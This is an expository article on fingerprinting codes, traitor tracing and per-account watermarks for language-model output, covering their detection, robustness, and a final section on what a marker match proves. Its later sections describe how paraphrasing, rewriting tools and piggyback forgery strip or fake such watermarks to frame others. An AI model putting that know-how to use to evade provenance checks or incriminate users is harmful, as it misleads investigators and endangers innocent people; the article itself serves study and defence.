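Boneh and Shaw introduced the standard way to analyse collusion in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, first presented in 1995. They treat each marked place as a position holding a 0 or a 1, and a recipient's marker as a string of these bits, called a codeword. Their marking assumption is that colluders can change only the positions where their copies differ. The pair above had the same words in their second paragraph, so they could not tell it was marked, and version 2 appears in anything they splice together. Peikert, shelat and Smith explain in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting* that where copies differ, colluders may publish either value or make the mark unreadable.

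The assumption about the material can be false. Two people who paraphrase a whole memo change every position, including those where their copies agree.

Even when the assumption holds, no code with two values per position can identify a colluder with certainty. Suppose three recipients, A, B and C, have different copies, and a leaked copy has the majority value of the three in every position. A and B could have made it without C. Where their copies agree, their shared value is the majority, and where they differ, they could have happened to choose C's value. Either other pair could have done the same, so any one of the three may be innocent.

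If no more than *c* recipients collude, a collusion-resistant code will very probably let the owner identify at least one of them, with very little chance of accusing anyone else.

### Boneh and Shaw's blocks

Boneh and Shaw arranged the bits in blocks. With four recipients and three positions in each block, the codewords are:

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
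| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

Before marking the copies, the owner secretly shuffles the nine positions, in the same way for every recipient. Suppose recipient 2 is innocent. Each of the others has the same bit throughout blocks 1 and 2, so they cannot tell which of those six positions belong to which block. Whatever they do, each block should end up with roughly the same number of 1s. A large difference in the number of 1s between blocks 1 and 2 is therefore evidence against recipient 2, and a large difference between blocks 2 and 3 is evidence against recipient 3.

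Only recipient 1 has any 1s in block 1, and only recipient 4 has any 0s in block 3. If neither of them colluded, block 1 is all 0s and block 3 is all 1s, so the number of 1s must jump somewhere between those blocks, and the jump points to a colluder.

The blocks have to be long enough for a jump to stand out from chance. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) illustrates the code with blocks of three positions, which are far too short for a majority to be good evidence. It accuses recipient 2 of leaking the string 001-011-111 because block 2 is the first with a majority of 1s. But recipients 1 and 3 could have produced that string together, without recipient 2, and the 1 in the first block can only have come from recipient 1.

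Protecting 96 recipients with an overall error of 0.1 per cent takes about 21 million positions, by the formula that Peikert and his colleagues quote. A code of that length protects against a coalition of any size, but few documents have that many places to mark. Peikert and his colleagues also showed that a better analysis can't shorten this code much. If the blocks are substantially shorter, colluders can make the number of 1s rise so smoothly from block to block that no jump reveals them.

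### Tardos's random biases

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, found a much shorter code by making the bits themselves random. The owner first decides how many colluders, *c*, the code should withstand and what probability, ε, of accusing any particular innocent recipient is acceptable. The number of positions is then

100 *c*<sup>2</sup> ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For three colluders and ε = 0.00001, the logarithm is 11.5, which rounds up to 12, so the code has 100 × 9 × 12 = 10,800 positions. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, set out the procedure with its original constants.

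The owner first draws a secret bias for each position, which is the probability that a recipient's bit there will be 1. To draw a bias, the owner picks an angle at random between almost 0 and almost 90 degrees and squares its sine, which makes extreme values more common than if the biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With three colluders, the biases run from 1/900 to 899/900, and about 38 per cent of them are below 0.1 or above 0.9.

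Next the owner draws every recipient's bits. If a position has a bias of 0.1, each recipient independently has a 10 per cent chance of receiving a 1 there.

When a copy leaks, the owner reads its bits and scores each recipient against it, using only the positions where the leaked bit is 1. At a position with bias *p*, a recipient whose own bit is 1 gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and one whose bit is 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At a bias of 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. At a bias of 0.9, nearly everyone has a 1, so a match adds only a third of a point and a mismatch subtracts 3.

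The owner then accuses everyone whose total exceeds 20*c*⌈ln(1/ε)⌉, which is 720 points in this example.

An innocent recipient's points average out to zero. At a bias of 0.1, the average is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0, and the same is true at any other bias. An innocent recipient's total has a standard deviation of at most √10,800, or 104 points, so 720 is almost seven standard deviations from zero. Three colluders will average about 1,190 points each. They can shift points among themselves, but they can hardly change the average, because under the marking assumption they must publish a 1 wherever all three of their copies have a 1.

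The biases have to vary because colluders could defeat a code made with fair coins. Suppose every bias were one half, and three colluders published the minority value wherever their copies differed. All three copies agree in a quarter of the positions, so each colluder matches the leak there. In the other three-quarters, each colluder holds the minority value a third of the time, which adds matches in another quarter of all positions. Each therefore matches the leak in half the positions, as an innocent person would. Extreme biases make this strategy incriminating. Where 1s are rare, the minority value is usually the only 1 in the group, and publishing it adds a lot of points to its holder's score.

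The limit on false accusations holds for a coalition of any size. If ten people collude against a code built for three, they may all escape, but they are no more likely to incriminate an innocent recipient. But ε applies to each innocent recipient, so with a million recipients the owner might wrongly accuse ten. To keep the risk of any false accusation at 0.1 per cent, the owner must set ε to one in a billion, which raises the length only to 18,900 positions.

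The scheme depends on keeping the biases and codewords secret, since colluders who knew them could choose changes that raise somebody else's score. The owner knows them and could forge a leak to frame a recipient. Asymmetric fingerprinting prevents this by delivering a marked copy whose exact codeword the owner does not learn. *Communication optimal Tardos-based asymmetric fingerprinting* describes a method that does this with Tardos's code and, for large files, sends little more data than the file itself.

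### How short the code can be

Tardos chose the constant 100 to make his proof work, and later researchers reduced it considerably. His proof that the owner will catch somebody covers coalitions of seven or more, and he remarked that it could be extended down to four. Blayer and Tassa derived more general conditions, which show that his constants also work for three. They also proved that a constant of 85 is enough for any coalition of two or more.

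In *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011), Laarhoven and de Weger lowered the constant to 23.79. They combined Blayer and Tassa's analysis with Boris Škorić and colleagues' scoring rule, which also counts positions where the leaked bit is 0. Counting those positions doubles the colluders' combined score, while innocent recipients' totals still vary no more than the original proof allowed.

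For large coalitions the constant falls to π<sup>2</sup>/2, or about 4.93, and a rough calculation explains why. After *m* positions, an innocent total has a standard deviation of √*m*. The chance that it lies more than *x* standard deviations above zero is roughly *e*<sup>−*x*²/2</sup>, so keeping that chance down to ε requires a threshold of about √(2*m* ln(1/ε)). Under the newer scoring rule, the colluders together collect about 2*m*/π points, or 2*m*/(π*c*) each. Their average reaches the threshold when

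*m* = (π<sup>2</sup>/2) *c*<sup>2</sup> ln(1/ε).

The calculation also shows why the number of positions needed grows with the square of the number of colluders. Doubling the number of colluders halves each one's share of the points, and the owner needs four times as many positions to compensate.

The length of any such code must grow at least as fast as the square of the coalition size, *c*. Peikert and his colleagues proved this for a limited class of codes, and Tardos proved it in general. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) gives the best possible length for large coalitions as about 2*c*<sup>2</sup> ln *n* for *n* recipients. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011) give a lower figure, with 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) in place of 2. Their logarithm should probably have been to base 2, which would make the two figures agree.

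| Result | Constant | Positions for three colluders, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos | 100 | 10,800 |
| Blayer and Tassa | 85 | 9,180 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, any coalition | 23.79 | 2,466 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, large coalitions | 4.93 | about 510, if it held for three |
| Best possible, large coalitions | 2 | about 210, if it held for three |

Simulations suggest that the constants in the proofs are larger than necessary. Blayer and Tassa tested four colluder strategies with 100 recipients and coalitions of five to twenty, and a constant below 8 was enough in most cases. The colluders did best by publishing a 1 wherever their copies differed. But these trials allowed an overall false-accusation rate of 0.5 to 2 per cent, so they are weak evidence that such a constant would be enough under a much stricter limit, and colluders might find a better strategy than the four tested.

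An owner can also shorten the code by accepting a higher chance of catching nobody. Blayer and Tassa argue that accusing an innocent person is much worse than missing a pirate, who will probably strike again. Laarhoven and de Weger give the example of a million recipients, a 0.1 per cent chance of accusing anyone innocent and a 50 per cent chance of missing the colluders. The constant is then 10.89, so a code against two colluders needs about 900 positions.

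The shortest codes require more computing. Scoring every recipient separately is quick, but some improved methods score pairs or larger groups together. There are 4,560 possible pairs among 96 recipients and about 500 billion among a million. Storage can also matter. Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues reduced it in *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes* by drawing the biases from a short list of values. For large coalitions, this also cuts the code to about a fifth of Tardos's length.

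### Tracing keys instead of copies

Traitor tracing applies similar mathematics to decryption keys. A pay-television company broadcasts the same encrypted programme to everybody, so it cannot mark each subscriber's copy, but it can give each decoder a different set of keys. If somebody sells pirate decoders, the company examines one and works out whose keys are inside. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) introduced schemes of this kind for broadcasts and databases.

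In their simplest scheme, the company splits the key to a programme into parts and encrypts each part several times, under different keys. Each decoder holds one randomly chosen key for each part. For 96 subscribers, up to three colluders and an overall error of 0.1 per cent, the formula quoted by Blayer and Tassa gives 67 parts with twelve keys each. A pirate decoder needs a key for every part, so if three colluders build one from their own keys, at least one of them must have supplied 23 or more. An innocent subscriber's keys will match five or six of those in the pirate decoder on average.

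The scheme needs far fewer positions than Tardos's because each position has twelve possible values instead of two, which makes accidental matches rarer. It also rests on a firmer assumption, because colluders cannot invent a working key that none of them has, whereas they can rewrite a paragraph that they all hold.

The two fields overlap. *Efficient Traitor Tracing from Collusion Secure Codes* (Billet and Phan, 2008) uses Tardos's code to decide which keys each subscriber receives. But no key scheme can trace a subscriber who records the decrypted programme and distributes the recording. To trace that subscriber, the company has to mark the programme itself.

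### Which material has enough room

A ten-paragraph memo with six versions of each paragraph carries 10 × log<sub>2</sub> 6, or about 26 bits. That is more than enough to tell 96 copies apart if the recipients don't collude, but even the shortest of the proven codes for three colluders is nearly a hundred times longer. With 26 positions and two colluders, Laarhoven and de Weger's formula for any coalition gives a uselessly weak guarantee that the chance of accusing a given innocent recipient is below 76 per cent.

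More versions per paragraph would help. An owner could use Chor, Fiat and Naor's scheme with paragraphs in place of keys, but would need to write 67 paragraphs in twelve versions each, or 804 in all. The scheme would also depend on the colluders copying whole paragraphs, because combining sentences from two versions would create a thirteenth that the owner never wrote.

Films have more room for marks, though less than their file sizes suggest, because the marks must survive compression and re-recording. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* puts the reliable capacity of video at about seven bits a minute, or 840 bits for a two-hour film. Tardos's original 10,800 positions would take nearly 26 hours of video. The code of about 900 positions for two colluders would take two hours and nine minutes. That code has only an even chance of catching them, but a studio that releases several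 films a year can try again with each release.

Large datasets suit these codes better. Alberta's list of electors has nearly three million entries, so 2,466 positions would affect fewer than one entry in a thousand. The province's current seeded records are vulnerable to collusion if each fake voter appears in only one copy. Two parties that compared lists issued on the same day could find all of their fake voters, because each would be missing from the other list. The agency could instead create 2,466 fake voters and use Tardos's biases to decide which recipients get which. Each list would contain about 1,230, and some would survive the comparison because they appear in both parties' copies. Checking the list against another source would still reveal them, since that breaks the marking assumption.

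A long text can also hold such a code if its exact words matter. With one choice between two wordings every twenty words, 2,466 positions take about 49,000 words, the length of a short novel. A novelist might reasonably mark an unpublished book this way, since pirates want the book as written. AI-generated text offers a choice at almost every word, so researchers have adapted these codes to watermarks for language models.

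A letter, an e-mail or a short memo cannot hold a code of this kind, nor can the few sentences a newspaper quotes from a longer report. If recipients of a short document may have compared copies, a match in the register is only a reason to investigate further.

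## Watermarks that tie AI-generated text to an account

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary that typically contains 50,000 or more. At each step the model gives every token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. After "The meeting was", "postponed" might have a probability of 30 per cent and "cancelled" 25 per cent.

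A language model often has several acceptable choices for the next token, so a secret key can bias the choice without making the text noticeably worse. Someone who has the key may see a pattern across a few hundred choices, though a single one proves nothing. Unlike a canary trap, this method doesn't require anyone to write alternative versions. Two recipients who compare answers also learn little, because a model rarely gives the same long answer twice.

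### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the method that many later schemes extend. Before the model chooses each token, software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, the model may choose only green tokens. This works badly when only one token makes sense. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but if the lists are of equal size, it has a one-in-two chance of being red and so being barred.

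A softer version adds a constant, *δ*, to the score of every green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by *e*<sup>*δ*</sup>. With *δ* = 2, the factor is 7.4, so if a green and a red token each had a probability of 50 per cent, the green one's rises to 88 per cent. If "Obama" is red and had a probability of 99 per cent, its probability is still at least 93 per cent.

The detector does not need the model. It uses the key to recreate the lists and counts the green tokens. If *G* of *T* tokens are green and *γ* is the share expected by chance, the score is

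*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The numerator is the excess of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. An unmarked text has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of scoring above 4.

Kirchenbauer and his colleagues generated about 500 texts of 200 tokens each with a small model, using equal lists and *δ* = 2. The texts averaged about 160 green tokens, where chance would give 100, and 98.4 per cent passed the threshold of 4. Most of the failures were predictable texts, such as passages the model had memorised.

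Light editing does not remove the mark. Changing a token can turn it red and alters the lists for the next token, so 200 changes can turn at most 400 tokens red. In a text of 1,000 green tokens, that would leave 600 green and a score of 6.3. Repetition can cause false alarms, however. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an unmarked biography gains a green token every time the full name appears, so the detector should count each pair of tokens only once.

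### Google's SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses to mark its Gemini chatbot's answers. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software uses a key and the last four tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1 for each round. In a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher score for that round wins each match, and ties are broken at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

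When two different tokens meet, the winner has a score of 1 unless both have 0, so its chance of scoring 1 is three-quarters instead of one-half. A match between two copies of the same token adds no evidence. If two tokens are equally likely, half the matches are between different tokens, and 62.5 per cent of first-round winners have a score of 1. If one of the two has a probability of 99 per cent, only 50.5 per cent of winners do. The detector averages the scores across all the rounds and tokens of a text.

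This kind of tournament keeps each token's probability the same as the model gave it, when averaged over many keys, because each candidate in a match is equally likely to win before anyone knows the scores. Google tested the watermark on about 20 million live Gemini answers, half of them marked. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates for marked and unmarked answers differed by 0.02 percentage points or less, which is consistent with chance. In a separate speed test, a 30-round tournament slowed a smaller model by 0.57 per cent.

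The published system is designed to show whether a text came from the watermarked model. To identify which account received the text, the provider needs a different pattern for each account.

### One key per account

The simplest way to tie text to an account is to give each account its own watermark key and keep the keys in the register. The provider can then score a leaked text with every key. An innocent account's key sorts the vocabulary independently of the text, so its green count should be close to chance.

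With 1,000 accounts, keeping the total false-accusation rate at 0.1 per cent limits each test to an error rate of one in a million, which takes a *z* of about 4.75. Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance and 70 per cent are green under the right key. The formula becomes

*z* = (0.7*T* − 0.5*T*) / √(0.25*T*) = 0.4√*T*,

which reaches 4.75 at about 141 tokens, or roughly a hundred English words. At that length the average marked text only just reaches the threshold, so about half of leaked texts would miss it. Catching 95 per cent of them takes about 245 tokens.

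The table gives the length at which an average marked text reaches the threshold, with a total false-accusation rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Green tokens under the right key | 1 account | 1,000 accounts | 1 million accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 955 | 2,260 | 3,600 |
| 60% | 239 | 565 | 900 |
| 70% | 60 | 141 | 225 |
| 80% | 27 | 63 | 100 |

The amount of text needed to identify an account grows slowly with the number of accounts. When 70 per cent of the tokens are green, going from 1,000 accounts to a million takes only 84 more tokens. A weaker watermark requires much more text, because halving the excess of green tokens quadruples the length needed.

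These figures rely on the normal curve, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that a *z*-score can produce more false positives than expected. The error is harmless here with equal lists, because the exact chance that an unmarked text of 141 tokens has at least 99 green ones is about 0.9 in a million. If only a quarter of the vocabulary were green, the same *z*-score threshold would wrongly flag about four unmarked texts in a million. A provider can avoid this error by calculating the exact probability.

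In practice, a badly chosen threshold can do far more damage. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) tests a scheme that scores a text with every key and reports the best match if it passes a threshold. The scheme wrongly flagged 17.8 per cent of unmarked texts with 20 keys and 29.5 per cent with 2,000. These rates are high partly because the researchers tuned the threshold on sample data instead of setting a strict limit on false positives.

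Their remedy is to give some tokens a mark shared by all accounts and the rest the account's own mark. The detector looks for the shared mark first, which takes one test regardless of the number of accounts. With 1,000 accounts, requiring both marks cut the false-positive rate from 23.1 to 9.2 per cent, which is still far too high to justify an accusation. The share of texts for which the detector gave the right answer, including the right account, also fell from 75.4 to 71.8 per cent.

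Testing every key also takes time. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach note in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* that ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users, too many for routine checks of this kind. Testing the keys of 1,000 accounts to trace one leak takes very little time.

### An account number in the text

Another approach uses one key for everybody and hides the account number in the text. Numbering 1,000 accounts takes ten bits. In a typical scheme, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to choose which of the ten bits each new token will help encode. It then favours one list of tokens if that bit is 0 and another if it is 1. The detector works out each bit by checking which list's tokens appear more often in the positions assigned to it, so it can read the whole number in a single pass.

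In a text of 200 tokens, each of the ten bits in the account number gets only about 20 votes. If 70 per cent of votes are right, the majority is right for about 97 per cent of bits, but all ten bits are right only 72 per cent of the time. Most of the wrong readings match an innocent account, because 1,000 of the 1,024 possible numbers are in use. With the same 200 tokens, using a separate key for each account would identify the right account about 84 per cent of the time and an innocent one 0.1 per cent of the time.

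A decoder may return a number even from unmarked text, according to *XMark* (2026). A longer number makes a false match to an account less likely, because the provider can leave most values unused. If it gives 1,000 accounts random 36-bit numbers, a number read at random has only one chance in 69 million of belonging to any of them. *XMark*'s own decoder first checks whether the votes are lopsided enough to suggest a mark.

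Recovering 36 bits from a short text is difficult, and *HiMark*, a tournament-based scheme from October 2026, still lists the sparse evidence for each bit as an obstacle. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest results so far. Its method can be pictured using a line from 0 to 1, on which each token takes up a length equal to its probability. A random point on the line then picks a token with the right probability.

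PURA uses the key to generate the point and shifts it along the line by a distance that encodes up to three bits of the account number. A point that passes the end of the line continues from the start. Since the shifted point is still equally likely to fall anywhere, the tokens keep their original probabilities. The detector can work out which shifts are likely by comparing the original point with the stretch of the line that the chosen token covers. A token with a probability of 90 per cent covers most of the line, so it reveals very little about the shift.

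The detector needs the original model or a smaller one from the same family to recreate the line. The table shows how often each method recovered the entire number from 200 unedited tokens in the PURA tests.

| Method | 12 bits | 24 bits | 36 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURA, original model | 99.8% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| PURA, smaller model | 99.1% | 97.1% | 91.7% |
| RS-BH, strong setting | 98.7% | 95.9% | 81.4% |
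| MPAC, strong setting | 99.1% | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| BiMark | 97.2% | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| StealthInk | 60.0% | 6.5% | 0.5% |

RS-BH and MPAC change the tokens' probabilities, and at these settings a trained classifier could tell marked texts from unmarked ones 62 per cent of the time for RS-BH and 68 per cent for MPAC. For PURA, its accuracy was 50.2 per cent, close to guessing.

The rates in the table cover only marked texts, so a provider cannot use them to estimate how often it would accuse an innocent account.

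Texts much shorter than the 200 tokens used in the PURA tests may not be able to carry a 36-bit mark. *ArcMark* (2026) calculates that, under simplifying assumptions, a mark that leaves the probabilities unchanged can carry at most about 0.28 bits per token, so 36 bits would need about 129 tokens. Real text may offer more or less choice than the calculation assumes.

Some account numbers can also be easier to read from the text than others, which would expose some customers to more risk. *QuantileMark* (2026) aims to make text quality and reliability the same for every number. It also assumes that the provider runs the detector, so an accused customer would depend on the accuser's test unless someone else could repeat it.

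### When several accounts contribute

If two users interleave paragraphs from their answers, the detector combines votes from both users' text on each bit and may produce a third person's number. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach proved that a provider can prevent this if the leak is long enough.

Their scheme replaces the account number with a codeword from a collusion-resistant code such as Tardos's. Each position in the codeword has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. For each block of text the model writes, the software picks a position at random and marks the block with the key for the account's bit at that position. To trace a leak, the provider tests the text for every key. Without protection against collusion, 1,000 accounts would need only ten positions, or 20 keys.

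Because the software picks positions at random, some come up several times before others come up at all. For a codeword with *L* positions, *L*(ln *L* + 6.9) blocks keep the chance of missing even one position to at most 0.1 per cent. Ten positions take about 92 blocks, and the 2,466-position code for three colluders described earlier would take about 36,000. A code that tolerates gaps is longer but needs fewer blocks.

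The number of blocks needed grows with the numbers of colluders and accounts at roughly the same rate as the length of Tardos's code. The blocks may come from many answers, in any order, and the users may adapt their prompts between answers. The proof gives growth rates rather than token counts, so a provider can't use it to determine whether a particular ten-page leak is long enough.

The scheme can also detect collusion. One account's text should never contain both keys for the same position, so finding both suggests that at least two accounts contributed.

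The proof requires a mark that nobody without the key can detect by any practical test, and the green list does not qualify. If users could tell which blocks carried the same key, they could publish only those and reveal only one bit. If the mark is detectable, the proof covers only users who publish nearly everything the model wrote for them, which few leakers would do.

*Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) treats mixed text as a separate problem. Its detector decides for each token whether a mark survives and which user's key made it. A detection under the wrong key counts as an error.

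Companies that license copies of a model can mark the model itself. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses Tardos-style codes for this and reports identifying the licensee at least 98.8 per cent of the time from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The method can also trace licensees who average their copies together, as long as the group is no larger than a chosen size. This helps if a copy of the model leaks, but an ordinary leaked passage does not include the probabilities.

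### Short answers and code

Detection is much weaker on short texts. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a mark on two models, with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts. The detector found about half of the marked texts at 100 tokens, and between a quarter and a third at 50. That threshold is also far too loose for tracing, because checking a text against separate keys for 1,000 accounts would wrongly flag about ten of them.

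*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) used a detector that averages scores as SynthID-Text does, also with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and detected 39 per cent of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent at 400. Kirchenbauer's group had detected 98.4 per cent at 200 tokens under a stricter threshold, but with an older model and a mark that distorts the token probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next token tends to be more predictable in larger models, and that training on human feedback can make it more so. Text from better models may therefore be harder to watermark.

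Computer code leaves even less room for a watermark, because the rules of the language and the task often determine the next token. In the same 2026 tests, detection of marked code stayed close to chance at every length. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the mark, so no detector could find it in them.

### Paraphrase and translation

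Edits damage a mark by removing marked tokens and by changing the context from which the detector recreates the lists or scores. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that a mark is more robust if it depends on fewer preceding tokens. If somebody replaces a random 10 per cent of tokens, a token and the one before it both survive 81 per cent of the time, but a token and the four before it all survive only 59 per cent of the time.

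Guo and colleagues tested how often the detector could recover an 18-bit number from 200 tokens of altered text, with PURA's error correction switched off. After they replaced 10 per cent of the tokens at random, the detector recovered the whole number from 85 per cent of texts. After a program called DIPPER paraphrased the texts, the rate was 38 per cent. With four rewriting methods designed to remove watermarks, it was between 9 and 23 per cent.

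Longer texts make the mark easier to read. Against the most damaging of the four methods, the detector read 78 per cent of individual bits correctly at 200 tokens and 98 per cent at 5,000. *DHMark* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different mark. Its detector made no errors on unedited texts of 500 tokens, but the paper recommends 1,000 to 2,000 tokens to withstand editing.

If half the marked tokens survive a paraphrase and the rest are green only by chance, the green share falls from 70 to 60 per cent. In the table for separate keys, the average text then needs 565 tokens instead of 141 to identify one account among 1,000.

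Translation should damage a watermark more than paraphrase does, because it replaces nearly every token. SynthID-Text works about equally well in the different languages a model writes in, but that doesn't show that the watermark survives when somebody translates marked English into French.

If a leaker rewrites the text with a second AI model that watermarks its output, the new watermark may point to the account used to rewrite it. Fu and Russell raise this as a privacy risk for people who rephrase text to conceal their identity.

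### Forged watermarks

A forger can try to make a text carry somebody else's mark, for example by collecting many marked texts, working out which tokens the mark favours, and writing new text that favours them too. Guo and colleagues note that this kind of attack relies on a bias that persists from text to text, so it doesn't work against marks that preserve the model's probabilities. Researchers have attacked some of those marks in other ways, though under stronger assumptions.

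Giving each account its own key makes it harder to frame a particular account, since the forger needs many texts written under that account's key. Someone who publishes a lot of AI-generated text gives a forger more text to use than someone who keeps it private.

A second kind of forgery is the piggyback attack, in which somebody changes a few words in a marked text to alter its meaning. The forger does not need to learn the pattern. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a marked text full of praise that becomes harsh criticism while keeping its mark. In a leak inquiry, somebody could add a secret to a harmless text that another user had published. The detector might correctly identify that user's account, although the user never had the secret.

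Robustness makes this problem worse, because a robust mark survives dishonest editing as well as honest editing. The paper that gave that example tries to separate the two by tying the mark to the meaning of the text, so that a paraphrase preserves it but a change of meaning breaks it. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) warns that ordinary software for comparing meanings often misses when a few words change the meaning a lot. *DualGuard* (2025) adds a second mark to help the detector find where the model's own text ends and the tampering begins.

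A provider that stores its answers can do a simpler check by searching those it sent to the account for the leaked passage. Dathathri and colleagues point out that keeping every answer raises privacy concerns. But the search could show that the account received the harmless part of the text and not the secret.

### Models trained on marked text

Someone who obtains a model's answers may train another model on them instead of publishing them. The new model can pick up the watermark's slight preference for green tokens. Sander and colleagues, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), call this trace radioactivity. They could tell with high confidence whether someone had fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on watermarked text. Without a watermark, the traces were hard to detect in the most realistic conditions.

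An investigator can look for the trace by collecting the new model's answers and scoring them with the key. If 51 per cent of its tokens are green instead of 50, reaching a *z* of 4.75 takes about 56,000 tokens, which are easy to collect from any model the public can query. If ten accounts supplied equal shares of the training text under separate keys, each might leave only a tenth of that excess. Finding one account's trace would then take a hundred times as many tokens, or about 5.6 million.

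As with other markers, the trace identifies the account, not the person who trained the model, since anyone could have trained it on answers the account holder had published.

### Canary strings in benchmarks

A canary string is a long random sequence that the makers of a benchmark, a set of test questions for AI models, put in every file. BIG-bench, a large benchmark released in 2022, contains one. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any files that contain it, so that their models do not see the answers before the test. If a model can reproduce the string, the string was almost certainly in its training data.

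A canary string is usually the same in every copy, so it can reveal a leak but not which copy leaked. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) instead tests unique marks, repeated about once every 32 words, in documents used for fine-tuning. The poems in one set averaged 336 words, so each carried about ten repetitions.

People can add a string to any document, including one written by hand, but they can only add the watermarks described above while a model is writing. However, anyone who knows the string can search for it and delete it, whereas a watermark has no single sequence to delete. The string test also works only if a model trained on the document memorises the string exactly, while a new model can pick up a watermark's preference for green tokens without memorising a sentence.

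A canary-string test cannot show conclusively whether a model trained on the benchmark. A model that repeats the string may have learned it from a web page that discusses the benchmark, and a model that does not repeat it may have trained on a copy of the questions from which somebody had removed the string.

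## What a match proves and what it does not

An investigator who finds a marker in a leaked copy has to establish five things before accusing anyone. For each, there is at least one alternative explanation under which the recipient linked to that marker is innocent.

| What has to be true | Rival explanation | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| The marker is authentic | Somebody forged it, or an editor's change happened to produce it | The whole leaked file, and a second marker that a forger would not know about |
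| The register is right | The sender mixed up two copies | The copies that reached the recipients' mailboxes |
| The match is not chance | An innocent recipient's copy happens to fit | The false-accusation rate, the number of recipients, and an independent marker |
| The copy left through its recipient | A thief took it, or somebody planted it to frame the recipient | Records of logins, forwarding and printing |
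| A particular person released it | An assistant, relative or colleague used the same account or desk | Messages, devices, witnesses or an admission |

If each of the five claims is 95 per cent certain, given that the ones before it are true, the whole accusation is only 77 per cent certain (0.95<sup>5</sup>). If each is 99 per cent certain, the accusation is 95 per cent certain.

### Frames, mistakes and shared accounts

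A simple way to frame a colleague is to photograph the marked copy on their desk and send the picture to a newspaper. The marker is authentic, the register correctly shows who received the copy, and the match is not a coincidence, so a better marker would not help. The investigator needs to find out who was in the room when the photograph was taken.

A forger can also put a real marker in a false document, much as forgers do with watermarks. Mondaq's *Leaks, Breaches, And Rogue Insiders* warns that generative AI can imitate a colleague's writing style or format a convincing internal document in seconds. An investigator should compare the leak with the original line by line, because a familiar style and layout prove little.

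Mistakes in the register are harder to notice. If a spreadsheet slips by one row when software sends out the copies, everybody receives the next person's version, and an investigator who later looks up a leaked copy will identify the wrong person. The investigator could find the error by checking the copies in the recipients' mailboxes, if they haven't been deleted.

The last two links were the difficult ones in both Alberta and Rooney's test. In Alberta, the agency's lawyer could identify the list but not how it had left the party. In Rooney's test, Vardy's agent could use the same account. Computer records can help. A login from an unfamiliar machine the night before a leak suggests theft. If the recipient forwarded the document to thirty colleagues, there are thirty more suspects with the same marker in their copies. But Mondaq describes modern audit trails as "technically rich but contextually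 thin". A log may show that somebody opened a file at midnight but not why.

### The chance that an innocent recipient matches

Suppose an owner has sent marked copies to 50 people, all of them innocent, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false match. The chance that at least one of them matches is

1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup> = 4.9 per cent.

The share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how often the recipients are the source of a leak. Suppose that of 1,000 leaks, 100 came from one of the 50 recipients and 900 from somewhere else, such as the owner's own office, and that a leaker's copy always matches. The 900 outside leaks produce about 43 cases in which exactly one recipient matches, all of them false. The other 100 produce about 95 cases in which only the leaker matches. An investigator who accuses whenever exactly one recipient matches will be wrong in 43 cases out of 138,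 or 31 per cent, even though each innocent recipient has only a 0.1 per cent chance of matching.

A second, independent marker with the same error rate reduces an innocent recipient's chance of matching both to one in a million. The chance that any of the 50 does so is 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. Among the 900 outside leaks, the expected number of false accusations falls from 43 to less than 0.05.

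This works only if the markers are independent. Blur in a photograph, for example, may make two markers misleading at once. If an innocent recipient who matches the first marker has a one-in-five chance of also matching the second, the chance of a false match on both among the 50 is 1 per cent instead of 0.005 per cent.

### Reality Winner and the six printouts

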